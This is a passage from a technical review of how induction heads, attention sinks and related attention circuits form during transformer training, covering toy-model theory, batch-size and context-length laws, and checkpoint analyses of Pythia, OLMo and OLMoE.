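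2. **Matching** forms next, in a time proportional to $N^2$. The untrained first layer gives each label only a faint trace of its own item, and the second layer gives the right label only a small share of its attention. Both shrink as $1/N$, so the signal shrinks as $1/N^2$.
3. **Previous-token attention** forms last, soon after matching, because by then it has a strong effect on the loss.

The total time is therefore proportional to $N^2$, and doubling the context quadruples it:

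$$\frac{T(2N)}{T(N)} \approx \frac{(2N)^2}{N^2} = 4$$

If the head forms after 1,000 steps with 16 pairs, it should need about 4,000 steps with 32 pairs and 16,000 with 64. If each step contains the same number of sequences, doubling the context also doubles the tokens per step, so the head needs about eight times as many tokens. The fourfold increase in steps is approximate because the proof only places the time between two fixed multiples of $N^2$, but the measured times did approach a quadratic curve.

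The law is based on a heavily simplified transformer with two layers, one head per layer, and no MLPs. A single matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, the heads have no value or output matrices, and each layer's output is concatenated to the residual stream instead of being added to it. The proof of the timing also assumes that only the three important numbers can change, the input vectors are all orthogonal, and the query always repeats the last item.

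Other experiments partly support this. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured the length of the plateau in a similar recall task and found that it grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs would make the plateau 4.8 times as long, and doubling the vocabulary would make it 1.7 times as long.

Markov chains give a very different result. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, *Physical Review X*, 2026) derives a formation time that grows roughly as $N/\ln N$, where $N$ is now the sequence length. Going from 256 to 512 states would multiply the time by about 1.8, or by about 1.6 if the model has to predict every state in the sequence and not just the last one.

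The likely reason is that a longer sequence of labelled items still contains only one useful pair, whereas a longer Markov sequence contains proportionally more occurrences of the current state. In the Markov sequence, the right positions therefore keep the same share of the context, which removes one of the two factors of $1/N$. How long an induction head takes to form thus depends on how often the context contains something worth copying, as well as on the context's length.

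Gibson and colleagues confirmed their formula for networks trained with plain gradient descent and a simple relative position encoding. The formula did not capture the effects of the more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings that large language models normally use.

Their analysis also explains how the model leaves the plateau. To a first approximation, the loss there is flat, and the model could just as well drift towards anti-induction, with both attention strengths negative. But in a random Markov chain, the next state is slightly more likely than average to be the one just before the current state. This small bias favours previous-token attention before that attention is useful for induction. When the researchers removed the bias by resampling the second-to-last state, previous-token attention at first grew quadratically with time instead of linearly.

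### How data diversity selects the circuit

A model can also use context without an induction head. If the training sequences come from a limited set of Markov chains, it can memorise all the chains, infer from the context which one generated the sequence, and recall that chain's probabilities. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) mapped which strategy a small transformer follows as the number of chains and the length of training vary. Gibson and colleagues later traced the circuits behind these strategies, using chains with ten states.

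The memorising circuit, which they call a task recognition head, also begins with attention to the previous token. The first MLP then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, instead of looking for matches, to produce a summary of the chain. The second MLP uses this summary and the current state to make the prediction. When the researchers transplanted the summary from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the model predicted as if the sequence came from chain B.

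Both circuits need previous-token attention and differ only in what the second layer does. The appearance of previous-token attention in this model therefore doesn't show that an induction head will follow.

Which circuit forms first depends on the number of chains. The model memorised when there were fewer than about 94 chains and formed an induction head when there were more. The induction head took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising took longer with each additional chain, so the boundary is where the two take equally long. In 64 runs at 94 chains that differed only in their random seed, the induction head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps.

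Two interventions support the idea of a race. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention for the induction circuit roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain behind each sequence made memorising faster and raised that number about tenfold. Neither intervention should matter so much if the boundary only marked the point where the model runs out of room to memorise. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Nallamala, 2025) studied the same question earlier in a small transformer and, as its title indicates, attributes the transition to the speed of learning.

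Capacity does matter with far more chains. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the induction head forms first, but the model later memorises the chains because recognising a known chain gives better predictions from a short context. Above 7,000, it apparently can't memorise them well enough to improve its predictions. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how the delay before memorising grows as chains are added, and a second method gives about 5,000. In a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the limit by a factor of ten.

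### Why in-context learning can fade

An induction head can therefore form at the expected time and later fade. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced in a two-layer model a case of fading that researchers had first reported in 2023 in a 12-layer transformer. They used the handwritten characters described above, but each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either read the label from the context or memorise it.

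To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers swapped the labels in test sequences. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25. The test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model must then label X. An answer of 25 comes from the context and an answer of 24 from memory. Early in training, the model answered from the context. Both strategies were present between about 3 and 20 million training sequences, and by the end the model answered from memory.

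The final strategy combines memorising with use of the context. The model learned to find the memorised label among those in the sequence, regardless of which character stood next to it. If the right label was missing from the context, the model did little better than chance.

The change was almost entirely in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. When the researchers put the finished model's second layer into earlier checkpoints, the behaviour after the initial jump hardly changed. The second-layer heads still performed the same operation, but on different input. An induction head's score can therefore collapse from one checkpoint to another even though its own weights have barely changed.

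The shared second layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. When labels changed randomly from sequence to sequence, so that only the context was useful, a new model plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly once the team gave it the second layer and output weights of the finished memorising model. Those weights might have kept traces of the earlier in-context phase, so the team repeated the test with a model trained only on data that had to be memorised. Its second layer also helped, but only when taken from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training.

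Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The slower strategy builds parts that the faster one can use, but it ends up with a lower loss and so displaces the faster one. They extended the three-part toy model so that the two strategies share two parts and each has one of its own. The extended model reproduced the faster strategy's rise and fall.

The toy model implies that in-context learning should last if it is as accurate in the long run as the competing strategy. It had been less accurate because each character came in 20 handwritten versions, so the query rarely looked exactly like its match in the context. When the researchers made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. Induction heads therefore don't always fade, and they didn't in Reddy's network either.

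### How closely these tasks resemble text

In most of these tasks, the context always contains the answer, but ordinary text often continues with a word that has not occurred yet. Reddy found that if even some of the sequences had no match in the context, the network always ended up memorising. But when the training data also included new items whose labels only the context could reveal, the network learned both to memorise and to use the context. Text is more like this mixture, since it contains familiar phrases as well as names that are new to the model.

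Word frequencies also matter. In most of these experiments every item is equally common, but in text a few words are very common and many are rare. Reddy tested a distribution roughly like that of words, in which the second most common item was half as frequent as the first, the third was a third as frequent, and so on. Reddy found that the network memorised the common items and used the context for the rest.

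The mathematical results need a stronger assumption, that tokens are interchangeable. A rule such as "repeat what followed last time" still works if every word is consistently replaced with another, but grammar and facts do not stay correct. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, relax this assumption somewhat. Their theory allows fixed associations between tokens, several heads per layer, and short blocks of relevant text scattered through a long context. They prove that a model which starts in a particular low-dimensional subspace never leaves it, but their evidence that models starting elsewhere move towards it is only experimental. When several circuits could solve a task, the initial weights determined which one formed, and small differences in those weights near a boundary changed the outcome.

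A few experiments come closer to natural text. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) analyses training on a target with two components, one that depends on the last few tokens and one that requires copying from earlier in the sequence. The model shifts sharply from the first to the second. The paper also includes experiments on natural-language training. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to language, and Gibson and colleagues did not test any large language models.

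The dependence between parts is the finding most likely to carry over to language models, because their induction heads need the same three operations. The numerical laws are much less likely to carry over, since they already differ between artificial tasks. Public checkpoints can't test the dependence directly, because clamping means intervening during training. A researcher could test it by retraining a small Pythia model on its original data and supplying the whole previous-token operation, not only its attention pattern, from the first step. If this dependence also causes the delay when models train on text, induction should then appear much earlier.

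## What sets the formation date

Some small language models start to form induction heads after about 20 million tokens, while the models that Olsson and colleagues studied formed theirs between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. To find out what sets the date, Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size and context length of models trained on ordinary web text. Baherwani and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and compared 50 Pythia runs that differ in size and random seed. The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models form induction heads sooner.

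### A law for batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, each on a billion tokens of English. In one series, every batch held 16 sequences and the context length ranged from 4 to 2,048 tokens. In the other, the context length was 1,024 tokens and the batch ranged from 4 to 512 sequences. The 18 models in these two series had two layers and 50 million weights. Three of them, with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, never formed induction heads. The fit includes the other 15, plus 14 larger GPT-2 models and six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights, for a total of 35.

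For each model, the team dated the start of the rise in the best prefix-matching score and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the rise starts after $U$ steps:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Each step uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens at formation is

$$N = UBC = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

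Doubling the batch cuts the number of steps before formation by 23 percent but raises the number of tokens by 55 percent. Doubling the context cuts the steps by 35 percent and raises the tokens by 30 percent. Larger steps therefore make the formation date earlier when it is measured in steps and later when it is measured in tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the number of tokens per step, since a larger sample gives a better estimate of how to change the weights, although doubling the tokens makes a step less than twice as useful.

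The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts is weaker evidence for the law than it looks, because both counts contain $B$ and $C$ and would rise together even if every model formed its heads at the same step. Cross-validation of the step counts is a stricter test. When the team fitted the law to 28 models and predicted the step counts of the other seven, the law explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation.

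The team also trained six of the settings three times with different random seeds. The table compares the averages with the law's predictions.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Steps observed | Tokens observed (millions) | Tokens predicted (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 | 16 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 | 27 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 | 46 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 | 60 |
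| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 | 170 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 | 407 |

Changing the seed makes little difference here, typically 2 to 16 percent. The law is within about 30 percent of the observed value in five settings and far off in one. It seems to overstate the benefit of very large steps. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of steps by only 11 percent, not the predicted 35 percent. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences reduced it by 16 percent, not the predicted 40 percent.

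### Pythia and OLMo

Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the law gives

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 1024^{0.63} \times 2048^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

At 2.1 million tokens per step, this is about step 390. With less rounding in the exponents it is step 409.

The date falls between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Xu's scores for Pythia 1B are compatible with it: the selectivity of L4·H4 had only just started to rise by step 512, and the best head was well above the cut-off of 50 by step 1,000. Pythia models were part of the fit, so this isn't an independent test of the law. A better test is to fit the law only to the six settings of the repeated GPT-2 runs, none of which used more than a quarter of Pythia's tokens per step. This fit gives a date of about step 330 for Pythia.

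For the original OLMo 1B, *OLMo* reports 21 billion tokens for the first 5,000 steps and 2,048 tokens per sequence. That is about 2,048 sequences per batch, for which the law predicts formation at 1.3 billion tokens, around step 300. The first checkpoint after the start of training is at 4.2 billion tokens, so the rise would begin too early for the checkpoints to capture, as Aoyama and colleagues assumed when they left OLMo out.

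The later OLMo 1B-0724 uses 2.1 million tokens per step. The law predicts a formation date of 0.7 billion tokens if its sequences have 4,096 tokens, or 0.8 billion if they have 2,048. Both dates are again before the first checkpoint, at 2.1 billion, but the heads may have formed after it. Xu's head-by-head analysis finds no induction head above the cut-off of 50 until 10 billion tokens, but a separate table in the same paper lists one of the three final heads as above 50 at 2 billion.

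If the later date is correct, OLMo 1B-0724 was much slower to form selective heads than Pythia, whose best head scored far above 50 at 2.1 billion tokens. A head's score always crosses the threshold after it starts to rise, but in Pythia the delay was short. The law has no term for the training text or the details of the architecture, both of which differ between the two models. Rescoring the OLMo checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 would show whether the law fails for OLMo.

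### Repeated word pairs

An induction head lowers the loss only if the text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues measure this repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "Mrs Dursley waved and Mrs Dursley smiled", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.29. The second "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" again, but the second "Dursley" is followed by a new word, so the reliability is 0.5.

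In a first experiment, the team kept the batch and context fixed and selected natural passages to vary the share containing a repeated pair from 30 to 100 percent. At 30 percent, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the score rise faster and end higher, but it had no significant effect on when the rise began. Induction heads did tend to form earlier with more repetition, and with so few settings, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

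Frequency and reliability are hard to separate in natural text, so the team generated text for 60 further models. A program chose each token according to how often it follows the previous one in web text, while steering the second half of each 64-token sequence towards a set frequency and reliability. The reliability at which induction heads appeared depended on the frequency:

$$\text{reliability} \approx 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

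The minimum reliability needed for heads to form rises from 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5 to 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.89 at 0.01. Reliability has more than twice the weight of frequency in the fit. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives the same number of repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in the first case. They did not form in the second, where copying what followed last time is wrong nine times out of ten.

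This boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. In 64-token passages of the team's web text, the frequency is 0.17 and the reliability is 0.07, far below the 0.30 that the formula requires, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads. This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven. A surname or a technical term tends to appear with the same neighbouring words, while "the" can precede almost anything, so an average reliability of 0.07 can include many words for which copying works well. Aoyama and colleagues applied the same repetition rate to every token in their generated text. They did not establish how much real words differ.

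They also trained models on wholly artificial languages. When each word was drawn independently of the one before, no head scored well on prefix matching, even when repetition was very frequent and reliable. But some of these models did well on logit attribution and recall, so they may copy by another mechanism that prefix matching doesn't detect. Near the boundary, heads formed only in the language that had both word categories and a realistic mix of common and rare words.

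The choice of corpus could therefore matter. In 2,048-token passages, using GPT-2's tokenizer, reliability is 0.56 in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, and 0.17 in the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used. It is about 0.3 in two other collections, FineWeb and Dolma. If OLMo 1B-0724's training text is also less repetitive than the Pile, the model's heads might start to form on time but strengthen more slowly, which would help explain Xu's late date.

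### Why longer contexts can speed up or delay formation

Doubling the context quadruples the number of steps to formation in the small-model theory, but reduces it by a third under the law for natural text. Both predict that formation takes more tokens, about eight times as many in the theory but only 1.3 times as many under the law.

Part of the difference comes from how the models train. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes a model that learns only from the last prediction in each sequence, so a longer sequence adds distractions but no more predictions to learn from. A language model learns from its prediction at every position. The theory also assumes that each training step uses the exact average over all possible data, which longer sequences can't improve. Real training estimates that average from one batch, and longer sequences improve the estimate.

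Another part comes from the text. The theoretical task has one useful pair at any sequence length, but in the web text, going from 64 to 2,048 tokens raises frequency from 0.17 to 0.53 and reliability from 0.07 to 0.17. *The emergence of sparse attention* shows why this might offset the extra distance. In its simplest model, the plateau's length depends on the context length divided by the number of times the relevant token appears, so doubling both leaves the plateau unchanged. In a recall task closer to induction, repetition within the context made learning up to four times as fast. Too much repetition was counterproductive, because the model could then do well enough by choosing the most frequent answer.

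An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues helps separate these causes. They trained four-layer transformers on cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The rule varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the earlier rows. They made the rows longer but kept the number of tokens per batch the same, so the number of predictions per step stayed about the same.

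Longer rows still lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing every head's attention towards the right cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. A long context therefore makes the right positions harder to find, even when the amount of data per step stays the same.

The law for text predicts the opposite under the same condition, that the number of steps should fall by 16 percent if the context doubles and the batch halves. Extra repetition is the most likely reason. The comparison is loose, though, because the cells to attend to have fixed relative positions, while an induction head has to match content.

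In text, too, longer contexts may make formation earlier only up to a point. In a further series with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that formation comes later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the gains from larger steps and more repetition level off while the search keeps getting harder, but they did not test this explanation. Olmo 3 starts with sequences of 8,192 tokens, which is outside the range where anyone has checked the law.

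### Ten runs at each of five sizes

Baherwani and colleagues tested all ten PolyPythias runs at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to predict the last token of a prompt containing a repeated string. At the smaller sizes, some runs never did. Runs of the same size succeeded at very different training steps, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

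The trend was similar for three other tasks: completing "atten" with "tion" after the whole word had already appeared, continuing a numbered list, and choosing "Mary" in the "Mary and John" sentence. Even small models learned to complete "atten" fairly early. Most runs around the size of the smallest GPT-2 never learned to choose "Mary".

"Never" may be too strong, because the test uses one prompt per task and requires the right token to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. Dahiya and Blondin tested only whether the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, and found that Pythia 160M ends up choosing correctly almost every time. The result also depends on the prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings in the copying task, only seven of the ten 410M runs solved all of them.

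The variation between runs has been attributed to the initial weights. But in PolyPythias the seed also changes the training batches, so either could be the cause.

### Patching attention between adjacent checkpoints

When Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint ("new") into the one before it ("old"), they began with one head at a time. They ran the prompt through the new checkpoint and recorded a head's attention weights. Then they ran it through the old checkpoint with only these weights replaced:

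$$\text{output}_t = W_O^{\text{old}} \sum_{s \le t} A^{\text{new}}_{t,s}\, W_V^{\text{old}} x_s^{\text{old}}$$

The head now uses its attention pattern from a later checkpoint, but the information it moves still comes from the old one. The increase in the correct token's probability measures how much the later pattern helps. The team repeated this for every head, chose the 16 whose later patterns helped most, and replaced those 16 patterns at the same time.

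Replacing 16 heads recovered most of the jump between the checkpoints, and replacing fewer recovered less. In the copying task, the 16 included one head that had come to attend to the previous token and another that had come to attend to the token to be copied. Both had spread their attention almost evenly at the old checkpoint.

The old checkpoint could therefore already produce the right answer when given the right attention patterns, and mainly lacked the patterns. The small-model theory predicts this, because in that theory copying forms before either attention pattern. In the clamping experiments, by contrast, supplying previous-token attention from the start of training made little difference, because the model still had to learn the other operations.

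However, the recorded patterns already point to the answer, because they come from a model that solves the same prompt. The experiment shows that the old checkpoint could use these patterns, but not why they appeared in that interval instead of 10,000 steps earlier. Patching them into much earlier checkpoints would show when the rest of the model became able to use them.

Many of the heads that helped most at early checkpoints were turning into attention sinks, and the team excluded any head whose attention to the first token rose at every position. The excluded heads may help by no longer adding irrelevant information. If so, part of the change consists of heads becoming less active on the task, and this selection omits that part.

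The 16 heads overlap only partly between strings. In the seven 410M runs that solved every string, two strings shared about six of their 16 heads on average, ranging from two in one run to ten in another. Chance would give one or two. The heads seem to include a shared set for copying, along with others that matter only for a particular prompt.

### Why some attention patterns take longer to find

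Baherwani and colleagues used a second artificial task to study how the number of relevant positions affects learning. The model receives a row of random bits and produces another row of the same length. Each output bit indicates whether a particular set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. The sets stay fixed throughout training, so the model must learn which positions each output bit depends on.

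With 8 input bits, a one-layer transformer learned the task no matter how many bits each output depended on. With 16, it had the most trouble when each output depended on about half of the bits. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. This pattern fits the number of possible sets of bits, since there are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight.

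Calculating the answer was not the main difficulty, because the model learned the hardest 16-bit version in under 1,000 steps when the team biased its attention towards the right positions. Without this help, its loss fell in separate drops. During one drop the team examined, two heads sharpened their attention together and the model learned a single output bit. The order and timing of the drops varied with the seed, much as the language models succeeded at different steps.

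Adding heads helped even when the total width stayed fixed, which made each head narrower. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn it early. This agrees with the earlier finding that extra heads speed up induction in a two-layer model. It could also explain why larger Pythia models succeed earlier, since Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 70M has 48. But larger models are also wider and deeper, and extra layers made this task harder to learn.

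Training on artificial data first can also change the formation date. In one experiment, 160M models trained briefly on nested brackets or cellular automata, then on web text for 5,000 steps. They tended to learn the "attention" completion earlier than models trained only on web text, even counting the tokens from the artificial data. The evidence is preliminary, with four seeds and no consistent benefit for numbered lists. If the result holds up, two models with the same batch size and context length could have different formation dates because of what they learned beforehand.

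### Does model size matter?

In Aoyama and colleagues' fit, the coefficient for model size is −0.003 (p = 0.97), with a 95 percent interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights, a factor of 138, that interval allows anything from a fall of almost half in the number of steps to a rise of 85 percent, so the fit rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. The evidence above 350 million weights consists of one run for each of four Pythia sizes, with no public checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, where the law's predicted date falls.

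The size ranges also differ. All the complete failures in the copying task were in models with 14, 31 or 70 million weights, and the first two sizes are smaller than any model in the fit. Very small models may be slow for reasons that stop mattering at around 100 million weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because Baherwani and colleagues found that models with 410 million weights also tended to succeed before those with 160 million.

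More importantly, the two studies date different events. Aoyama and colleagues date the point when the best head's score begins to rise, while Baherwani and colleagues date the point when the right answer becomes the most probable one. In a larger model, the best head's score could begin to rise at the same step and the right answer could still become the most probable one sooner, for instance because more heads contribute to it.

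Aoyama and colleagues also dated the rise in recall accuracy, which measures the whole model's behaviour, and again found no significant effect of size, so the difference is not simply that size affects behaviour but not heads. They tested recall on random tokens, where few other continuations are plausible. In an ordinary prompt, the model has to give the copied token a higher probability than other plausible continuations, and in the "Mary and John" sentence it also has to choose between two names, so success on such prompts depends on much more than the first induction head.

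Most plausibly, batch size and context length largely determine when induction begins, while model size affects how soon a model can use it reliably in a given task. Researchers could test this directly with the PolyPythias checkpoints by recording the best prefix-matching score and success on the copying prompt in all 50 runs. If this reading is right, the scores should begin to rise at about the same step at every model size, and the delay before the first correct answer should be shorter in larger models.

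## The order in which different kinds of head appear

Most heads in a finished model do something other than induction, and researchers have dated when several of these other kinds appear. The studies use different models and criteria, and the choice of criterion can reverse the order, so the dates may not form a reliable sequence from simple patterns to complicated ones.

### Four kinds of head in Pythia

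Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made the first broad comparison. They looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and tested performance alone in the two largest models. There were four tasks:

- choosing "Mary" in the "Mary and John" sentence
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
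- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"
- choosing a pronoun that matches a name such as Paul

MLPs do most of the work in the last two tasks, so the dates for heads come from the first two.

At each checkpoint, the team estimated how much each connection in the model contributes to a task, then searched for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that keeps at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They scored the heads in this circuit for four functions, added up the scores for each function, and scaled the totals to show how each changed over training.

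| Kind of head | Function | Rise in score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Copies what followed the current token before | Soon after 2 billion |
| Successor | Raises "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Attends to the right name and copies it | 2 to 8 billion |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers an earlier word that the model already expects | Same period, at varying speeds |

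Performance on the year task improved just after the induction heads appeared. Performance on the "Mary and John" sentences improved when the name-mover heads appeared or slightly later.

The dates were similar across model sizes. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn a task sooner, and sometimes learned it later. On the "Mary and John" sentences, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. This is compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models succeed earlier, because the largest model they compared had 410 million weights.

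Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. All Pythia models trained on the same text, so they would learn these skills at similar times. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't measure how often each skill is useful in the text, and the shared batch order, batch size or context length could also make the dates similar.

The method also makes a head's date depend partly on when the model learns the task. A head counts only if it belongs to the circuit, and circuits found before a model can do the task are generally meaningless. A head could therefore attend to the right name long before its score rises, so the close match between name-mover heads and performance is less informative than it looks.

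### Induction heads and attention sinks

Xu compared the timing of induction heads and attention sinks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B-0724 and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu screened every head at eight to ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly logarithmically, and dated each milestone to the first checkpoint that met it. Three induction heads reach a selectivity ratio of 50 at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. Half of all heads are sinks only later, at 300, 264 and 419 billion tokens respectively.

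For each milestone, the table gives the interval, in billions of tokens, from the last checkpoint that missed it to the first that met it.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads (ratio of 50) | 1.1 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | 20 or earlier |
| 30 previous-token heads (ratio of 30) | 1.1 to 6.3 | 52 to 117 | 20 or earlier |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 1.1 to 6.3 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 41 |
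| 30% of heads are sinks | 21 to 80 | 117 to 264 | 41 to 104 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |

Xu concludes that induction heads form before sinks by a factor of 10 to 20 in OLMo and OLMoE. The intervals between checkpoints are consistent with any factor from 5 to 26 in OLMo. In OLMoE, they give only a minimum of 5, because its induction heads had already formed by the first public checkpoint. By the same milestones, the factor in Pythia is at least 13, but Xu leaves Pythia out of the claim because its sinks reach 10 percent in the same interval in which its first three induction heads appear.

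Comparing three induction heads with half of all heads is also uneven, since half means 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in each of the other two models. A large gap would appear even if the first head of each kind formed at the same time. Unequal counts also make the previous-token row misleading. In OLMo, previous-token heads seem to arrive after the induction heads that depend on them, because the milestone requires 30 previous-token heads and an induction circuit needs only a few.

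The evidence for the order of first appearance is much weaker. OLMoE already has both induction heads and about nine sinks at its first checkpoint. In Pythia, at least one head has an induction ratio above 50 by 2.1 billion tokens, while the first sinks appear between 1.1 and 6.3 billion.

Xu's results for OLMo contradict each other. Xu puts the first sink at 10 billion tokens, in layer 4 (counting from zero), but elsewhere reports no sinks in any layer through 52 billion tokens. If the earlier date is right, OLMo's first sink appeared at about the same time as its induction heads, and the large gap measures how long sinks took to spread. Rescoring the checkpoint at step 5,000 would settle this.

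The milestones for sinks are also sensitive to the exact cut-off. At 21 billion tokens, 38 of Pythia's 128 heads were sinks, one short of 30 percent. With one more, Pythia would have reached that milestone at 21 billion tokens instead of 80 billion. In OLMoE, 50.8 percent of heads were sinks at 419 billion tokens, so a cut-off of 51 percent would have delayed the milestone to 838 billion.

The definition of a sink is also fairly loose, since a first-token ratio of 30 may require only about 11 percent of a head's attention to go to the first token. Many of these heads may attend to it far more strongly, but a rule requiring most of the attention would probably give later dates.

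Finally, there is only one training run per model. In all three models, sinks spread after the first induction heads appear, so this order is unlikely to be an accident of one seed, though the particular dates could easily depend on the seed.

### Why the first two layers have no sinks

None of the three models has a sink in layer 0 or 1 at any checkpoint, even after about 5 trillion tokens in OLMoE. Xu notes that earlier researchers saw the same division in the fully trained Llama 2 7B, whose first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens.

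Xu calls this an architectural limit that holds from the start of training. The earliest checkpoints do little to support that, because Pythia has no sinks in any layer through the first 1.1 billion tokens. Later checkpoints are much better evidence. In the finished OLMo, none of the 32 heads in the first two layers are sinks, while 207 of the 224 heads above them are.

For layer 0, a possible reason is that a sink has to distinguish the first position from the others, but the keys come directly from the token embeddings. These models encode position through the distance between tokens, so if a text opens with an ordinary word, nothing in that word's key marks it as the first. The first position becomes distinctive only after layer 0, because heads at that position can attend only to the first token, while at later positions they can mix several tokens.

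Layer 1 could use that difference, so its lack of sinks needs another explanation. Xu proposes that sinks become useful only once the residual stream combines information from several positions, and argues that the input to layer 1 doesn't yet combine it because layer 0 has no sinks. This doesn't follow, because a head that isn't a sink can still move information between positions, as a previous-token head does. Perhaps heads in layer 1 can usefully attend to nearby tokens from most positions and so seldom need a sink for spare attention, but nobody has tested this.

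The boundary above layer 1 also varies between models and during training. Pythia never develops sinks in layers 2 or 3. In OLMo, layer 2 has no sinks at 117 billion tokens, but 11 of its 16 heads are sinks at 264 billion. In OLMoE, layer 2 has none until about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Xu also reports that sinks start in the middle layers of every model and spread outwards. This fits Pythia, where they first appear in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14, and OLMoE, where they first appear between layers 7 and 13. It doesn't fit OLMo well, because at 117 billion tokens all 19 of OLMo's sinks are in layers 3, 4 and 5 of its 16 layers.

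### Data, architecture and the shape of the rise

The share of sinks jumps from 7 to 70 percent between two OLMo checkpoints but rises through several intermediate values in OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference to architecture, on the grounds that both models were trained on the DCLM web collection and only OLMoE routes tokens through separate sub-networks.

The two models trained on different datasets. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) names Dolma 1.7 as the training data, while Ai2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024) lists OLMoE-mix-0924. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report that 3.86 trillion of that mix's 4.06 trillion tokens come from DCLM, and that most of the rest is code, scientific papers and mathematics, partly taken from Dolma 1.7. They state that OLMoE differs from the OLMo models in architecture, training data and several training settings.

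Unlike OLMo, OLMoE normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, which changes how easily a head can concentrate on one token. Muennighoff and colleagues list this as a design choice separate from the routing. Comparing the two models therefore can't show whether routing, normalisation, data or something else changed the spread of sinks.

The comparison between Pythia and OLMo, which Xu treats as a test of the training text, has the same problem. But the corrected label helps explain why OLMo's induction heads appear late. By Aoyama and colleagues' measure, repetition is less reliable in Dolma than in the Pile. If this also holds for Dolma 1.7, the training text could be part of the explanation.

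Whether a rise looks like a jump or a ramp depends on the horizontal axis. OLMo gained 63 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, or 0.43 points per billion. OLMoE gained 39 points between 20 and 104 billion tokens, or 0.46 per billion, and Pythia gained 19 points between 6.3 and 21 billion, or 1.3 per billion. Measured in tokens, OLMo's average rise was the slowest of the three, though the actual rise could have been much faster during part of that interval.

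### Retrieval heads in OLMo 2

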